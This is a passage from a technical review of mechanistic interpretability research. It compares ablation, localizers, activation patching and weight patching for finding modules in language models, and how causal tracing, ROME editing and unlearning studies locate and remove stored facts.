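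The average Jaccard overlap was 12.9 per cent for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0 per cent for two from different domains. The sets are of equal size, so two tasks share about 23 per cent of their neurons within a domain and about 6 per cent across domains. A clustering algorithm that was not given the domains sorted the tasks into groups that nearly matched the four domains, with an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

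To check these estimates causally, they ablated each task's neurons while the model worked on each of the other tasks, 2,070 combinations in all. Every ablated neuron received the value it takes on the other version of the target question. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when source and target came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not. The figures by domain are:

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost: own neurons, same domain | Points lost: own neurons, other domains | Points lost: other domains' neurons, this domain |
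|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The last two columns give evidence against the difficulty artefact. Formal reasoning loses the most accuracy when its own neurons are removed, but only 1.9 points when equally large sets of neurons from other domains are removed. This suggests that the larger loss is not simply due to fragile tasks. Removing the formal reasoning neurons also lowers accuracy in the other domains by only 3.0 points, so the damage is not general.

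The average of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 combinations within a domain. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the average to 19.1. The evidence is weak for social reasoning, because its tasks lost more from their own domain's neurons than from other domains' neurons, but the difference was not statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.074 and 0.146).

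### Similar wording and similar answers

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, which alone could lead a model to use the same neurons for them. To test this, Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. Agreement with the four domains was 0.39 using sentence embeddings (vectors that represent a sentence's meaning), 0.12 using word counts and 0.04 using one model's own token vectors, well below the 0.78 for neurons. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they controlled for prompt similarity. The coefficient for domain was 0.14 when they measured similarity with sentence embeddings and 0.38 to 0.47 with the other measures, so similar meaning accounts for some of the pattern.

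Another check used GPT-2 small, where overlap was 2.67 times as high within domains as across them. Most of this difference came from language, the one domain the model can handle, and without the language tasks the ratio fell to 1.57 (p = 0.05). So the prompts and the method do not produce four groups in every network. But GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning question, which left little effect for patching to measure. A competent model might still share neurons between tasks for superficial reasons that would not show up in GPT-2.

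Some tasks may share neurons because their answers take the same form, which the wording controls do not account for. Most of the formal tasks end in a number, and several social tasks end in a word for an emotion. Han and colleagues ranked neurons at the position just before the answer, so some of the shared neurons may help to produce a type of word rather than to reason.

A free-text example suggests that this account is incomplete. When asked how heat affects a rubber band, Qwen2.5-32B with its physical-reasoning neurons set to zero wrote grammatical sentences but drew wrong conclusions. It got the physics right but made grammatical errors when its language neurons were set to zero instead. This is only one example, and it involved ablating the top 5 per cent of neurons rather than the top 0.1 per cent.

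### Formal and functional language abilities

Earlier work on smaller models found a much weaker separation. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, tested the distinction between formal and functional competence from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023). Formal competence is the ability to produce well-formed language, and functional competence is the ability to use language for other purposes, such as reasoning or recalling facts.

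Hanna and colleagues chose five tasks of each kind and five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 85 per cent of the model's performance when everything outside it received activations from a corrupted prompt. The circuits consisted of connections between attention heads, MLPs, inputs and outputs.

If language had its own module, the circuits for different formal tasks should overlap strongly. Their median Jaccard overlap was 0.15, barely above the 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, which are nearly the same task.

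Hanna and colleagues got a somewhat different result when they tested behaviour. They ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured its faithfulness there, where 1 means full performance and 0 means no better than on the corrupted prompt. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between two formal tasks, 0.14 between two functional tasks, and 0.01 or 0.05 between the groups, depending on direction. These scores are all low, but when they clustered the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own group. This grouping was even clearer for circuits made of whole components or single units.

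The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 10 have an overlap of only 0.05, but if those 10 account for most of each circuit's performance, each circuit may perform the other's task quite well. Hanna and colleagues therefore treat cross-task faithfulness as a valid measure of similarity in its own right. One weakness of this measure is that a circuit can score well on a task because it leaves out parts that normally work against the right answer.

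### Localizers borrowed from neuroscience

A localizer finds brain regions by contrasting two conditions, such as reading sentences and reading lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this contrast to language models. They recorded the output of every layer for 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and selected the 1 per cent of units whose activation was most reliably higher for sentences.

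Zeroing these units severely impaired language in all ten models, while zeroing random units had little effect. For instance, Mistral-7B with these units zeroed continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool". The researchers also looked for a reasoning network by contrasting hard with easy arithmetic, and for a social network by contrasting stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Only three of the ten models showed signs of a specialised reasoning network, and only four showed signs of a social one.

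AlKhamissi and colleagues expected that removing a specialised reasoning network would hurt performance more on harder maths problems. General damage could produce the same pattern, so the evidence has to come from comparison with removing random units. Even for language, that comparison does not establish selectivity, because AlKhamissi and colleagues observe that a model without its language units cannot perform any task posed in words. Hanna and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the damage. Some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in their layer. Selecting units by contrasting their activations across conditions tends to pick these large ones, and zeroing them damages the whole model.

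*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) extended the reasoning and social tests to 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Ablating the top-ranked units did no more harm than ablating random or bottom-ranked ones. On a set of maths problems, ablating the bottom-ranked units did significantly more harm. On all three social benchmarks, ablating the units from the arithmetic localizer did more harm than ablating those from the social localizer, the opposite of what would be expected if the localizers had found selective units.

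The bottom-ranked units are a questionable control, though. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least involved in the task, but the ranking puts units last when they respond more to easy arithmetic than to hard arithmetic, and such units could well contribute to arithmetic.

Localizers work better for narrow functions. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences for 67 rules of English, using half of the sentences to find units and half to test them. Ablating these units lowered accuracy by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units, but the average loss ranged from 0.76 to 20.91 points across models. Rules for determiner-noun agreement shared 69 per cent of their units with each other and 10 per cent with other rules. Rules about quantifiers shared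 only 2 per cent with each other, slightly less than with other rules. "Language" may therefore be too broad a category to be a single module.

### Why the results differ

Han and colleagues found separate reasoning domains, and Jamaa and colleagues did not. Differences between models cannot explain this, because four of the six models Han and colleagues studied also appear in the other study: Mistral-Small-24B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B.

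The selection method is a more likely reason. A localizer selects units by how their activity differs between two conditions, while attribution patching also takes into account how much each unit affects the answer. Han and colleagues also used different units, the hidden neurons of MLPs, whereas the localizer studies used single coordinates of the residual stream, which are less likely to correspond to functions. No experiment has compared the two methods on the same models, tasks and units, so we don't know how much the method and the choice of units each contribute.

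Model size could contribute to the contrast with Hanna and colleagues, since the two sets of models do not overlap. The choice of tasks probably contributes. Five of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks concern agreement, compared with two of the five formal tasks in Hanna and colleagues' study. Agreement is the category in which Kryvosheieva and colleagues found shared units. Many of the formal-reasoning tasks are also closely related, such as the same kind of sum in digits and in words.

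Part of the difference comes from circuit size, which Hanna and colleagues let vary from 0.71 per cent of a model's connections for subject–verb agreement to 3.00 per cent for questions about coloured objects. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their overlap would be only 0.71/3.00, or about 0.24. Han and colleagues used the same number of neurons for every task, which avoids this limit but may include too many neurons for one task and too few for another.

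### From selective damage to a module

The cut-off at 0.1 per cent also affects how modular a network looks. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with other cut-offs, measuring overlap in all six models and ablation in Qwen2.5-32B. In this table the ablation figures give the four domains equal weight:

| Neurons per task | Overlap within / across domains | Points lost within / across domains |
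|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% / 2.4% | 15.0 / 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% / 3.0% | 18.3 / 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% / 4.7% | 29.0 / 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% / 10.2% | 43.0 / 16.6 |

The separation persists at every cut-off, but these figures do not show where a module ends. As the sets grow, the ratio between the two losses falls from about 13 to 2.6, while the difference rises from 14 to 26 points. The smallest sets are highly selective but leave most of the ability intact, while the largest remove much more of it but also damage other abilities. The top 0.1 per cent is better described as the selective core of a mechanism than as the whole mechanism.

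The measured importance of even this core depends on the type of ablation. When Han and colleagues used mean ablation in Qwen2.5-32B instead of swapping in values that favour the wrong answer, the loss fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points within formal reasoning and from 19.6 to 6.2 within language. The larger losses therefore partly measure how strongly these neurons can push the rest of the network towards wrong answers.

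Swapping values can also hide damage across domains, because it does not affect neurons whose activation is the same in both versions, such as one that helps the model read any sum. Mean ablation has less of this problem, and the language neurons were still selective under it, since ablating them lowered scores in other domains by only 0.6 points. The contrast was small for physical reasoning, which lost 1.8 points when its own neurons were ablated and 0.9 when those of other domains were.

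The smaller effect for social reasoning has at least two possible explanations. The models may spread social reasoning over more neurons, so removing the top 0.1 per cent leaves enough to perform the tasks. Or the nine tasks, which cover emotions, beliefs, goals, social roles and norms, may depend on several functions. Results for the individual tasks would help distinguish these possibilities, because separate functions should appear as smaller blocks within the table.

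Domains could also share some machinery despite the low average overlap. Two random sets of 0.1 per cent of the neurons would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.05 per cent, so the 3.0 per cent across domains is about 60 times the chance level. The average loss of 2.5 points over 1,490 combinations could also include a few strong dependencies. The average would be the same if 50 combinations lost 50 points each and the rest lost less than one.

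Shared parts do not guarantee a shared function either. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes lesions to attention heads that make a model's text resemble a particular type of aphasia. Lesions found on a Cinderella task and a sandwich task shared some heads, but a lesion found on one task rarely produced the intended impairment on the other.

Separable abilities may still depend on each other. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) gives the example of vision, which is separable from language in the brain but still influenced by it. Han and colleagues point out that predicting a word near the end of a detective novel can require deduction, an understanding of motives and some physics at once. Their tasks mostly isolate one of these abilities at a time, so the ablations do not show how the neurons for different abilities work together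 on such a text.

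## Modules that store, route or produce: which evidence finds which

Ablation shows which tasks depend on a part of the network, but not whether that part stores what the network learned, passes it on or turns it into words. Removing any of these three kinds of part can harm the same tasks, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

### A chain of three parts

Suppose that a network consists of three parts in a row. Part A multiplies the input $x$ by its weight $a$, part B multiplies the result by $b$, and part C multiplies that by $c$:

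$$y = c\,b\,a\,x.$$

In the base model, $a = 0$ and $b = c = 1$, so the output is always 0. Further training raises $a$ to 1 and leaves $b$ and $c$ alone, so the specialised model outputs $x$. For $x = 1$, three experiments give these outputs:

| | Part A | Part B | Part C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised model, with this part's output set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base model, with this part's activation from the specialised model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
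| Base model, with this part's weight from the specialised model | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Of the three tests, only copying the weights singles out A. Ablation makes every part look necessary, and activation patching makes every part look sufficient because the activations of B and C already contain the effect of A's new weight.

The behaviour still needs B and C, but the base model already had them. Copying weights one at a time can also fail. If $a$ and $b$ had both been 0 in the base model, copying either weight alone would leave the output at 0, and only copying both would restore the output.

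### Weight patching

Sun and colleagues turned the experiment in the last row into a method for language models. They take a base model and its instruction-tuned version, which has the same architecture but was trained further to follow instructions. They give both models the same prompt, copy one component's weights from the tuned model into the base model, and measure how far this moves the base model towards the tuned one.

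The components are attention heads and single MLP neurons. For a head, they copy the query and output weights but not the key and value weights, which several heads share in many current models. For a neuron, they copy the outgoing weights and both sets of incoming weights. (In these models, a neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream and multiplies them.)

The method also needs a measure of success. In indirect object identification, one can compare the scores of two names, but an instruction such as "answer in capital letters" affects the whole response. Sun and colleagues therefore use a direction in the residual stream as their yardstick. They run the tuned model on prompts $x_i$ that contain the instruction and on matching prompts $x'_i$ without it, and average the difference in the stream $h_\ell$ at a chosen token position:

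$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h_\ell(x_i \mid M_{\text{tuned}}) - h_\ell(x'_i \mid M_{\text{tuned}})\big].$$

Next they add this direction to the base model's stream, one layer at a time, and choose the layer where it restores the most instruction-following. In the smallest model, this anchor layer is the 17th of 28. The anchor score $F(M, x)$ is the similarity between model $M$'s stream at that layer and the direction $v$. The effect of copying component $c$'s weights is the share of the gap between the two models that it closes, averaged over prompts:

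$$E_{\text{weight}}(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{F(M_{\text{base}}^{\,c\,\leftarrow\,\text{tuned weights}}, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}{F(M_{\text{tuned}}, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}\right].$$

If the anchor score is 0.2 in the base model and 0.7 in the tuned one, and copying one neuron's weights raises it to 0.25, the effect is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The activation effect $E_{\text{act}}(c)$ is calculated the same way, except that the base model receives the component's activation from the tuned model's run on the same prompt. Because both effects are measured on the same scale, any difference between them comes from the kind of intervention.

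The smallest model has about 229,000 neurons, and an exact test requires a separate run for each. Sun and colleagues therefore screen them with a first-order estimate, the counterpart of attribution patching for weights:

$$\hat E_{\text{weight}}(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{G(x)}\sum_{p \in c} \Delta\theta_p\,\frac{\partial F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}{\partial \theta_p}\right],$$

where $\Delta\theta_p$ is how much tuning changed weight $p$ and $G(x)$ is the gap in the denominator above. For neurons, this shortened the analysis from about 25 hours to 6 seconds in the 3-billion-parameter model, and from 20 days to 28 seconds in the 13-billion-parameter one. The estimate and the exact method agreed on 80 per cent of the top 1,000 neurons in the smaller model but on only 49 per cent in the larger one. An estimated ranking of neurons in a large model is therefore a list of candidates for exact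 tests.

### Early neurons, middle heads and late neurons

Sun and colleagues studied six instructions from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The six were to avoid commas, add a title, write several sections, put the response in quotation marks, highlight a given number of sections, and write in English capitals. They chose these because the directions extracted for them worked reliably, while those for the other IFEval instructions were too weak. The results may therefore not hold for instructions that the model does not represent along one strong direction.

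Sun and colleagues' main example is the instruction to use capitals in Llama-3.2-3B. Activation patching pointed mostly to attention heads in the middle layers and to nearby neurons, while weight patching pointed to neurons in early layers. The two lists had little in common. The chain example gives a reason to expect such a difference, but noise in either method could also cause it, so they tested the components by removing and restoring them.

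Before the anchor layer, removing a few of the heads that activation patching ranked highest sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little of it. Removing the neurons that weight patching ranked highest reduced performance more, and restoring them recovered much more of the behaviour. After the anchor layer, components can no longer affect the anchor score, so Sun and colleagues measured how close the base model's next-token probabilities came to those of the tuned model. Neurons were again necessary and largely sufficient, while heads restored little.

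Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons act as sources of the instruction signal, middle heads gather and route it, and late neurons produce the required output. The important heads in the tuned model attended much more to the instruction than randomly chosen heads or the same heads in the base model did, which fits a routing role. The late neurons' outgoing weights corresponded more clearly to recognisable words, and the damage from removing these neurons grew roughly in proportion to the number removed. Removing a fairly small set of early neurons could make performance collapse suddenly, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Scores for single neurons may therefore understate the combined effect of such a set.

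The restoration test is somewhat biased towards weight patching, because Sun and colleagues restored each set of components by copying its weights. This gives an advantage to sets chosen for the effect of copied weights. In the chain, part B would fail this test even though copying its activation restores the output completely. The results are good evidence that tuning made much of its change in the early neurons, but weaker evidence that these neurons matter more than the heads during a run.

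Copying either set of a neuron's incoming weights alone identified many of the same neurons as copying all its weights, but copying only the outgoing weights did much worse. Tuning therefore seems to have changed mainly when these neurons respond, rather than what they write to the residual stream.

To test selectivity, Sun and colleagues copied the top 2,000 early neurons for one instruction into the base model and tested all six instructions. Recovery was usually strongest for the instruction used to find the neurons, but other instructions often recovered in part. The six instructions thus seem to share an arrangement of sources, routers and output neurons, but each uses partly different components. These sets of components are candidates for functional modules with some shared parts.

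### Tracing backwards from the heads

If the early neurons supply the middle heads, tracing backwards from the heads should lead to those neurons. For each of the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest, Sun and colleagues identified the 200 neurons that supplied it most strongly, and compared them with the neurons found by weight patching. The overlaps, averaged over the six instructions, were:

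| Model | Best-matching head | Average over 20 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.54 | 0.37 |

An overlap of 0.35 corresponds to about 70 of the 200 neurons. This is far above chance, since even 2,000 neurons drawn at random from the layers before the anchor in the smallest model would include fewer than 2 per cent of those 200. The capitals instruction, which is the main example, is also the most favourable one, with the highest average overlap in all three models (between 0.41 and 0.51). The lowest average was about 0.2, for highlighted sections in the 8-billion-parameter model.

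The two lists are not independent, however. To trace backwards from a head, Sun and colleagues first compute the direction $g$ in which its input would have to change to raise the anchor score. They then score each earlier neuron $n$ by

$$E_{\text{link}}(\text{head}, n) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{G(x)}\sum_{p \in n}\Delta\theta_p\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_p}\big\langle \text{input to head},\, g\big\rangle\right].$$

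This formula is close to the first-order estimate for weight patching. Both multiply the change in each weight by a derivative that measures that weight's influence on the anchor score, but this one counts only influence through the head's input. A neuron whose weights barely changed during tuning will score near zero in both. Activation patching only determines which heads the tracing starts from.

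The overlap is therefore consistent with the proposed route from early neurons to middle heads, but agreement between two separate methods would be stronger support. A more independent check would leave out $\Delta\theta$ and use path patching in the tuned model to measure how each neuron affects each head. Tracing back from random heads in the same layers would also show how much overlap to expect whichever heads one chooses.

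### Model merging as a test

Weight patching locates what post-training changed. If the base model already had neurons for writing capital letters and tuning only connected them to the instruction, the method would find the new connection but not those neurons, which would correspond to parts B and C in the chain. Parameter decomposition avoids this limitation because it works on a single model. Tuning also changes many things besides instruction-following, so weight patching relies on the anchor direction to pick out the relevant changes.

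Even so, copying the changed weights of only the top 5 per cent of heads and neurons into the base model restored a substantial part of its instruction-following. The sets chosen by weight patching consistently did better than those chosen by activation patching.

Sun and colleagues also used the scores to merge models. They started from three specialised versions of Llama-2-13B, trained for instructions, mathematics and code. For each component $c$, they computed a score $s_k(c)$ for each specialised model $k$, set negative scores to zero, and combined the weight changes in proportion to the scores:

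$$\theta^{(c)}_{\text{merged}} = \theta^{(c)}_{\text{base}} + \sum_k \alpha_k(c)\,\Delta\theta^{(c)}_k, \qquad \alpha_k(c) = \frac{\max(s_k(c), 0)}{\sum_m \max(s_m(c), 0)}.$$

A neuron that scores 0.03 for code and 0.01 for instructions receives three quarters of the code model's change and one quarter of the instruction model's. If no model has a positive score, all receive equal shares. The average results on six benchmarks were:

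| Models merged | Plain averaging | Best other merging method | Merging by weight-patching scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and instructions | 34.05 | 34.53 | 37.75 |
| Code and mathematics | 29.79 | 33.74 | 33.16 |
| Instructions and mathematics | 34.61 | 36.74 | 37.65 |
| All three | 33.41 | 36.99 | 37.79 |

The method had the best average score in three of the four combinations, all three of which include the instruction model. Its lead in these three comes from IFEval, the benchmark that also supplied the six instructions. When merging the code and instruction models, for example, it scored 53.97 on IFEval, compared with 40.30 for plain averaging. On the other five benchmarks taken together, an existing method did slightly better in each of the three combinations.

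The merging test is useful because it measures complete behaviour rather than similarity to an internal direction. It supports the claim that the scores identify components that matter for following instructions, but provides much less evidence about whether the scores identify the sources of mathematical or coding ability.

### Three meanings of "localised"

Instruction tuning provides a natural pair of models to compare, but pretraining usually doesn't provide one for an individual fact, because there is no second model that differs only in lacking that fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Researchers have therefore tried to find stored facts within a single model, and they have used "localised" in three senses.

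A fact is representationally localised if it can be read from a small set of units, for instance with a probe. It is causally localised if intervening on a small set of units changes whether the model expresses it. It is editably localised if editing a small region of the weights can change the fact while leaving others intact. All three definitions depend on how many units or weights count as small, because a large enough set will always qualify.

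In the specialised version of the chain, one can read the answer from the output of any part, and ablating any part removes the answer. Doubling any one of $a$, $b$ or $c$ changes the output from $x$ to $2x$. Further training changed only $a$, but editing $c$ would be just as easy, so successfully editing a fact at some location does not prove that the network stored it there.

### Knowledge neurons and causal tracing

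In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai and colleagues used gradients to find individual MLP neurons that contributed to particular facts in BERT, an earlier language model. Suppressing these neurons made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. This is causal evidence, but it does not show that the neurons are specific to facts. Niu and colleagues (2024) later found that the same procedure identifies neurons for grammatical patterns, and that changing the neurons often shifts the probabilities without changing the model's answer.

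Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to locate facts by layer and token position. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses random noise instead of a second prompt. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". For the corrupted run, they added noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from giving the correct answer.

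The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At this token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, and attention mattered more than the MLPs there.

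Restoring an early state might help only because later MLPs process it. To check this, Meng and colleagues kept the MLP outputs at the subject position fixed to their noisy values while restoring the stream. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring higher layers kept most of its effect. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact.

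To test this, they changed weights as well as activations. Their editing method, ROME, treats the output matrix $W$ of one MLP as a memory that turns keys into values. The MLP's hidden activations at the last subject token form the key $k_*$, and the new fact requires the output $v_*$. The edit is a rank-one matrix:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}, \qquad C = KK^{\top},$$

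where the columns of $K$ are keys from ordinary text. Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*),$$

which is zero if the numerator is zero. Among all changes that produce $v_*$, this one disturbs the outputs for the keys in $K$ the least.

On a standard set of 10,000 edits, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6 per cent, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model had stored the fact. It is more informative to test whether the new fact carries over to paraphrases and whether unrelated facts stay the same. Meng and colleagues found that ROME did well on both tests, while the other methods usually did well on only one.

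### Tracing does not predict the best layer to edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether editing works best in the layers with the largest causal tracing effects, as it should if tracing finds where a model stores a fact. The test used 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range researchers usually edited, yet edits within that range worked for those facts too.

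At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of a ROME edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7 per cent may reflect how badly edits worked in the last layer. But ROME's high success rate does not account for the whole result. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

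Tracing helped most when the editing task closely resembled it. In that task, Hase and colleagues added noise to the subject and trained the weights to produce the right answer anyway. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that middle layers are interchangeable, but it undermines using causal tracing to choose among them. Causal tracing still identified a useful token position, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens.

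Newer evidence suggests that recalling a fact often takes several layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first found the earliest layer after which they could freeze the representation of "Angela Merkel" and still get "German". They then searched for a small set of earlier layers sufficient to produce this representation. The skipped layers received activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English", so they could not supply the right fact. In their illustration, processing the name in layers 4 and 8 alone was enough.

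For most facts, the search found more than one layer, often with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers, usually longer and deeper in the network. Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit succeeds when it changes a necessary step in this process, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. Because the search mixes activations from two prompts, it shows that the model can use an alternative path, but not that it does so in a normal run.

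### Unlearning and the source of a fact

Overwriting an answer and removing the information behind it are different goals. Suppose that the chain has two outputs, one for completing a sentence and one for answering a multiple-choice question:

$$y_1 = c_1\,b\,a\,x, \qquad y_2 = c_2\,b\,a\,x.$$

Setting $c_1$ to zero removes the fact from sentence completions but leaves it available for multiple-choice questions, while setting $a$ to zero removes it from both. An experimenter who tested only sentence completions ($y_1$) would not see the difference.

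Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) made a comparison of this kind in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, using Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. (Unlearning means removing particular information or abilities from a trained model.) In one task, they edited which sport the model associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes, for example replacing basketball with baseball. They fine-tuned only a chosen part of the model, and gave the main alternatives the same number of trainable weights.

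Guo and colleagues chose the part of the model in two ways. Output tracing, which includes causal tracing and attribution patching, ranks components by their effect on the final answer. The other method identifies the MLP layers that look up the fact. For athletes, they chose the layers where a probe's accuracy in reading the sport rose quickly. For more varied facts, where probing was impractical, they first used path patching to find components that act directly on the answer, then looked for the MLPs that supply those components.

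On multiple-choice questions about the edited athletes, models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer more often, by over 40 percentage points. Guo and colleagues also retrained each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered as much as 63 per cent of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20 per cent after edits at the lookup layers. Because the retraining data didn't include the tested athletes, the recovered answers suggest that the information was still in the weights.

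Probes supported this explanation, since they could still recover the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited at output-tracing sites. This test somewhat favours the lookup layers, which Guo and colleagues had selected using probes, but the multiple-choice and retraining tests do not have this bias. The lookup layers' advantage was also smaller in some other tasks. For example, when the goal was to change the sport of every basketball player, most choices of components performed about equally well. Retraining could not distinguish them either, because a model can learn the rule for all basketball players from half of them.

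The results of Hase and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues are compatible. Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether the new answer appeared, and edits in many places can make it appear. Guo and colleagues also measured whether the old information remained. Their lookup method for varied facts used activation-level evidence too, so such evidence can help find a source if one measures effects on intermediate steps as well as on the final answer.

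### When the location is known in advance

Nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact, so checking one localisation method against another only shows whether they agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing where the facts would be stored before training. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Text about each group could update only that group's randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights, while ordinary text could update all of them.

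Boglioni and colleagues then used existing unlearning methods to remove the details of people in three groups while keeping the details of people in the other three. The methods did well when judged by their outputs, but they were very imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could bring the supposedly removed details back. When the researchers specified which weights a simple gradient-based method should change, it removed the details more thoroughly and resisted these attacks.

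This is strong evidence that precise localisation can help, but the setting is artificial, since a random scattering of individual weights is unlikely to resemble how a network normally stores facts. The known location is also only where training could write the details. The model still needs other weights to retrieve them, as it does with a source found by weight patching.

Lee and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, finding that restricting changes to the correct region did not always improve the balance between forgetting and retaining knowledge. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of measure, since a method can make a fact harder to recover without doing less damage to other knowledge.

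The damage from removing a fact also depends on the structure it shares with other knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) describes an experiment that varied only the model, keeping the data and unlearning algorithms fixed. Models with less entangled representations achieved a better balance between forgetting and retaining under all three algorithms tested. Knowing the source of a fact is therefore not enough to remove it selectively if other knowledge depends on the same structure.

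### Matching the test to the module

The table covers sources, routers and output neurons, along with three kinds of module that these methods can easily miss.

| Module type | Evidence that detects it | Evidence that misses it | Check to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source that training changed | Weight patching between paired models | Activation patching alone, which can score later parts just as highly | Retrain on half of the removed facts and test the other half |
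| Router that gathers and passes on a signal | Activation patching and ablation | Weight patching, if training left the router's weights unchanged | Path patching from the suspected source |
| Output neurons | Ablation, measured on next-token probabilities | Scores taken at an earlier layer | Test the same ability with a different form of answer |
| Part that the base model already had | Ablation on several tasks | Weight patching between the base and specialised models | Parameter decomposition of a single model |
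| Store with a backup elsewhere | Removing both stores together | Removing either store alone | Search for alternative paths |
| Module spread over many neurons | Ablating a fitted subspace | Ranking neurons one at a time | Ablate the subspace on tasks not used to fit it |

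## When methods name different parts

Weight patching and activation patching can select different components for the same instruction and both be right, because weight patching finds where training made a change, while activation patching finds where the signal passes. Other disagreements are harder to resolve. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right but their experiments were not comparable.

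Two methods can identify different parts for at least four reasons, and each needs its own test. More than one reason can apply at once.

| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| One method is wrong | Repeat the measurement with an exact method, or in a network whose mechanism is known |
| The methods detect different real properties | Check whether one set of parts feeds the other, for instance with path patching |
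| Several mechanisms suffice | Keep each set of parts alone, then remove each set, then remove both |
| The behaviour is defined too loosely | Split the task into narrower versions and repeat both methods on each |

### Exact measurements that mislead

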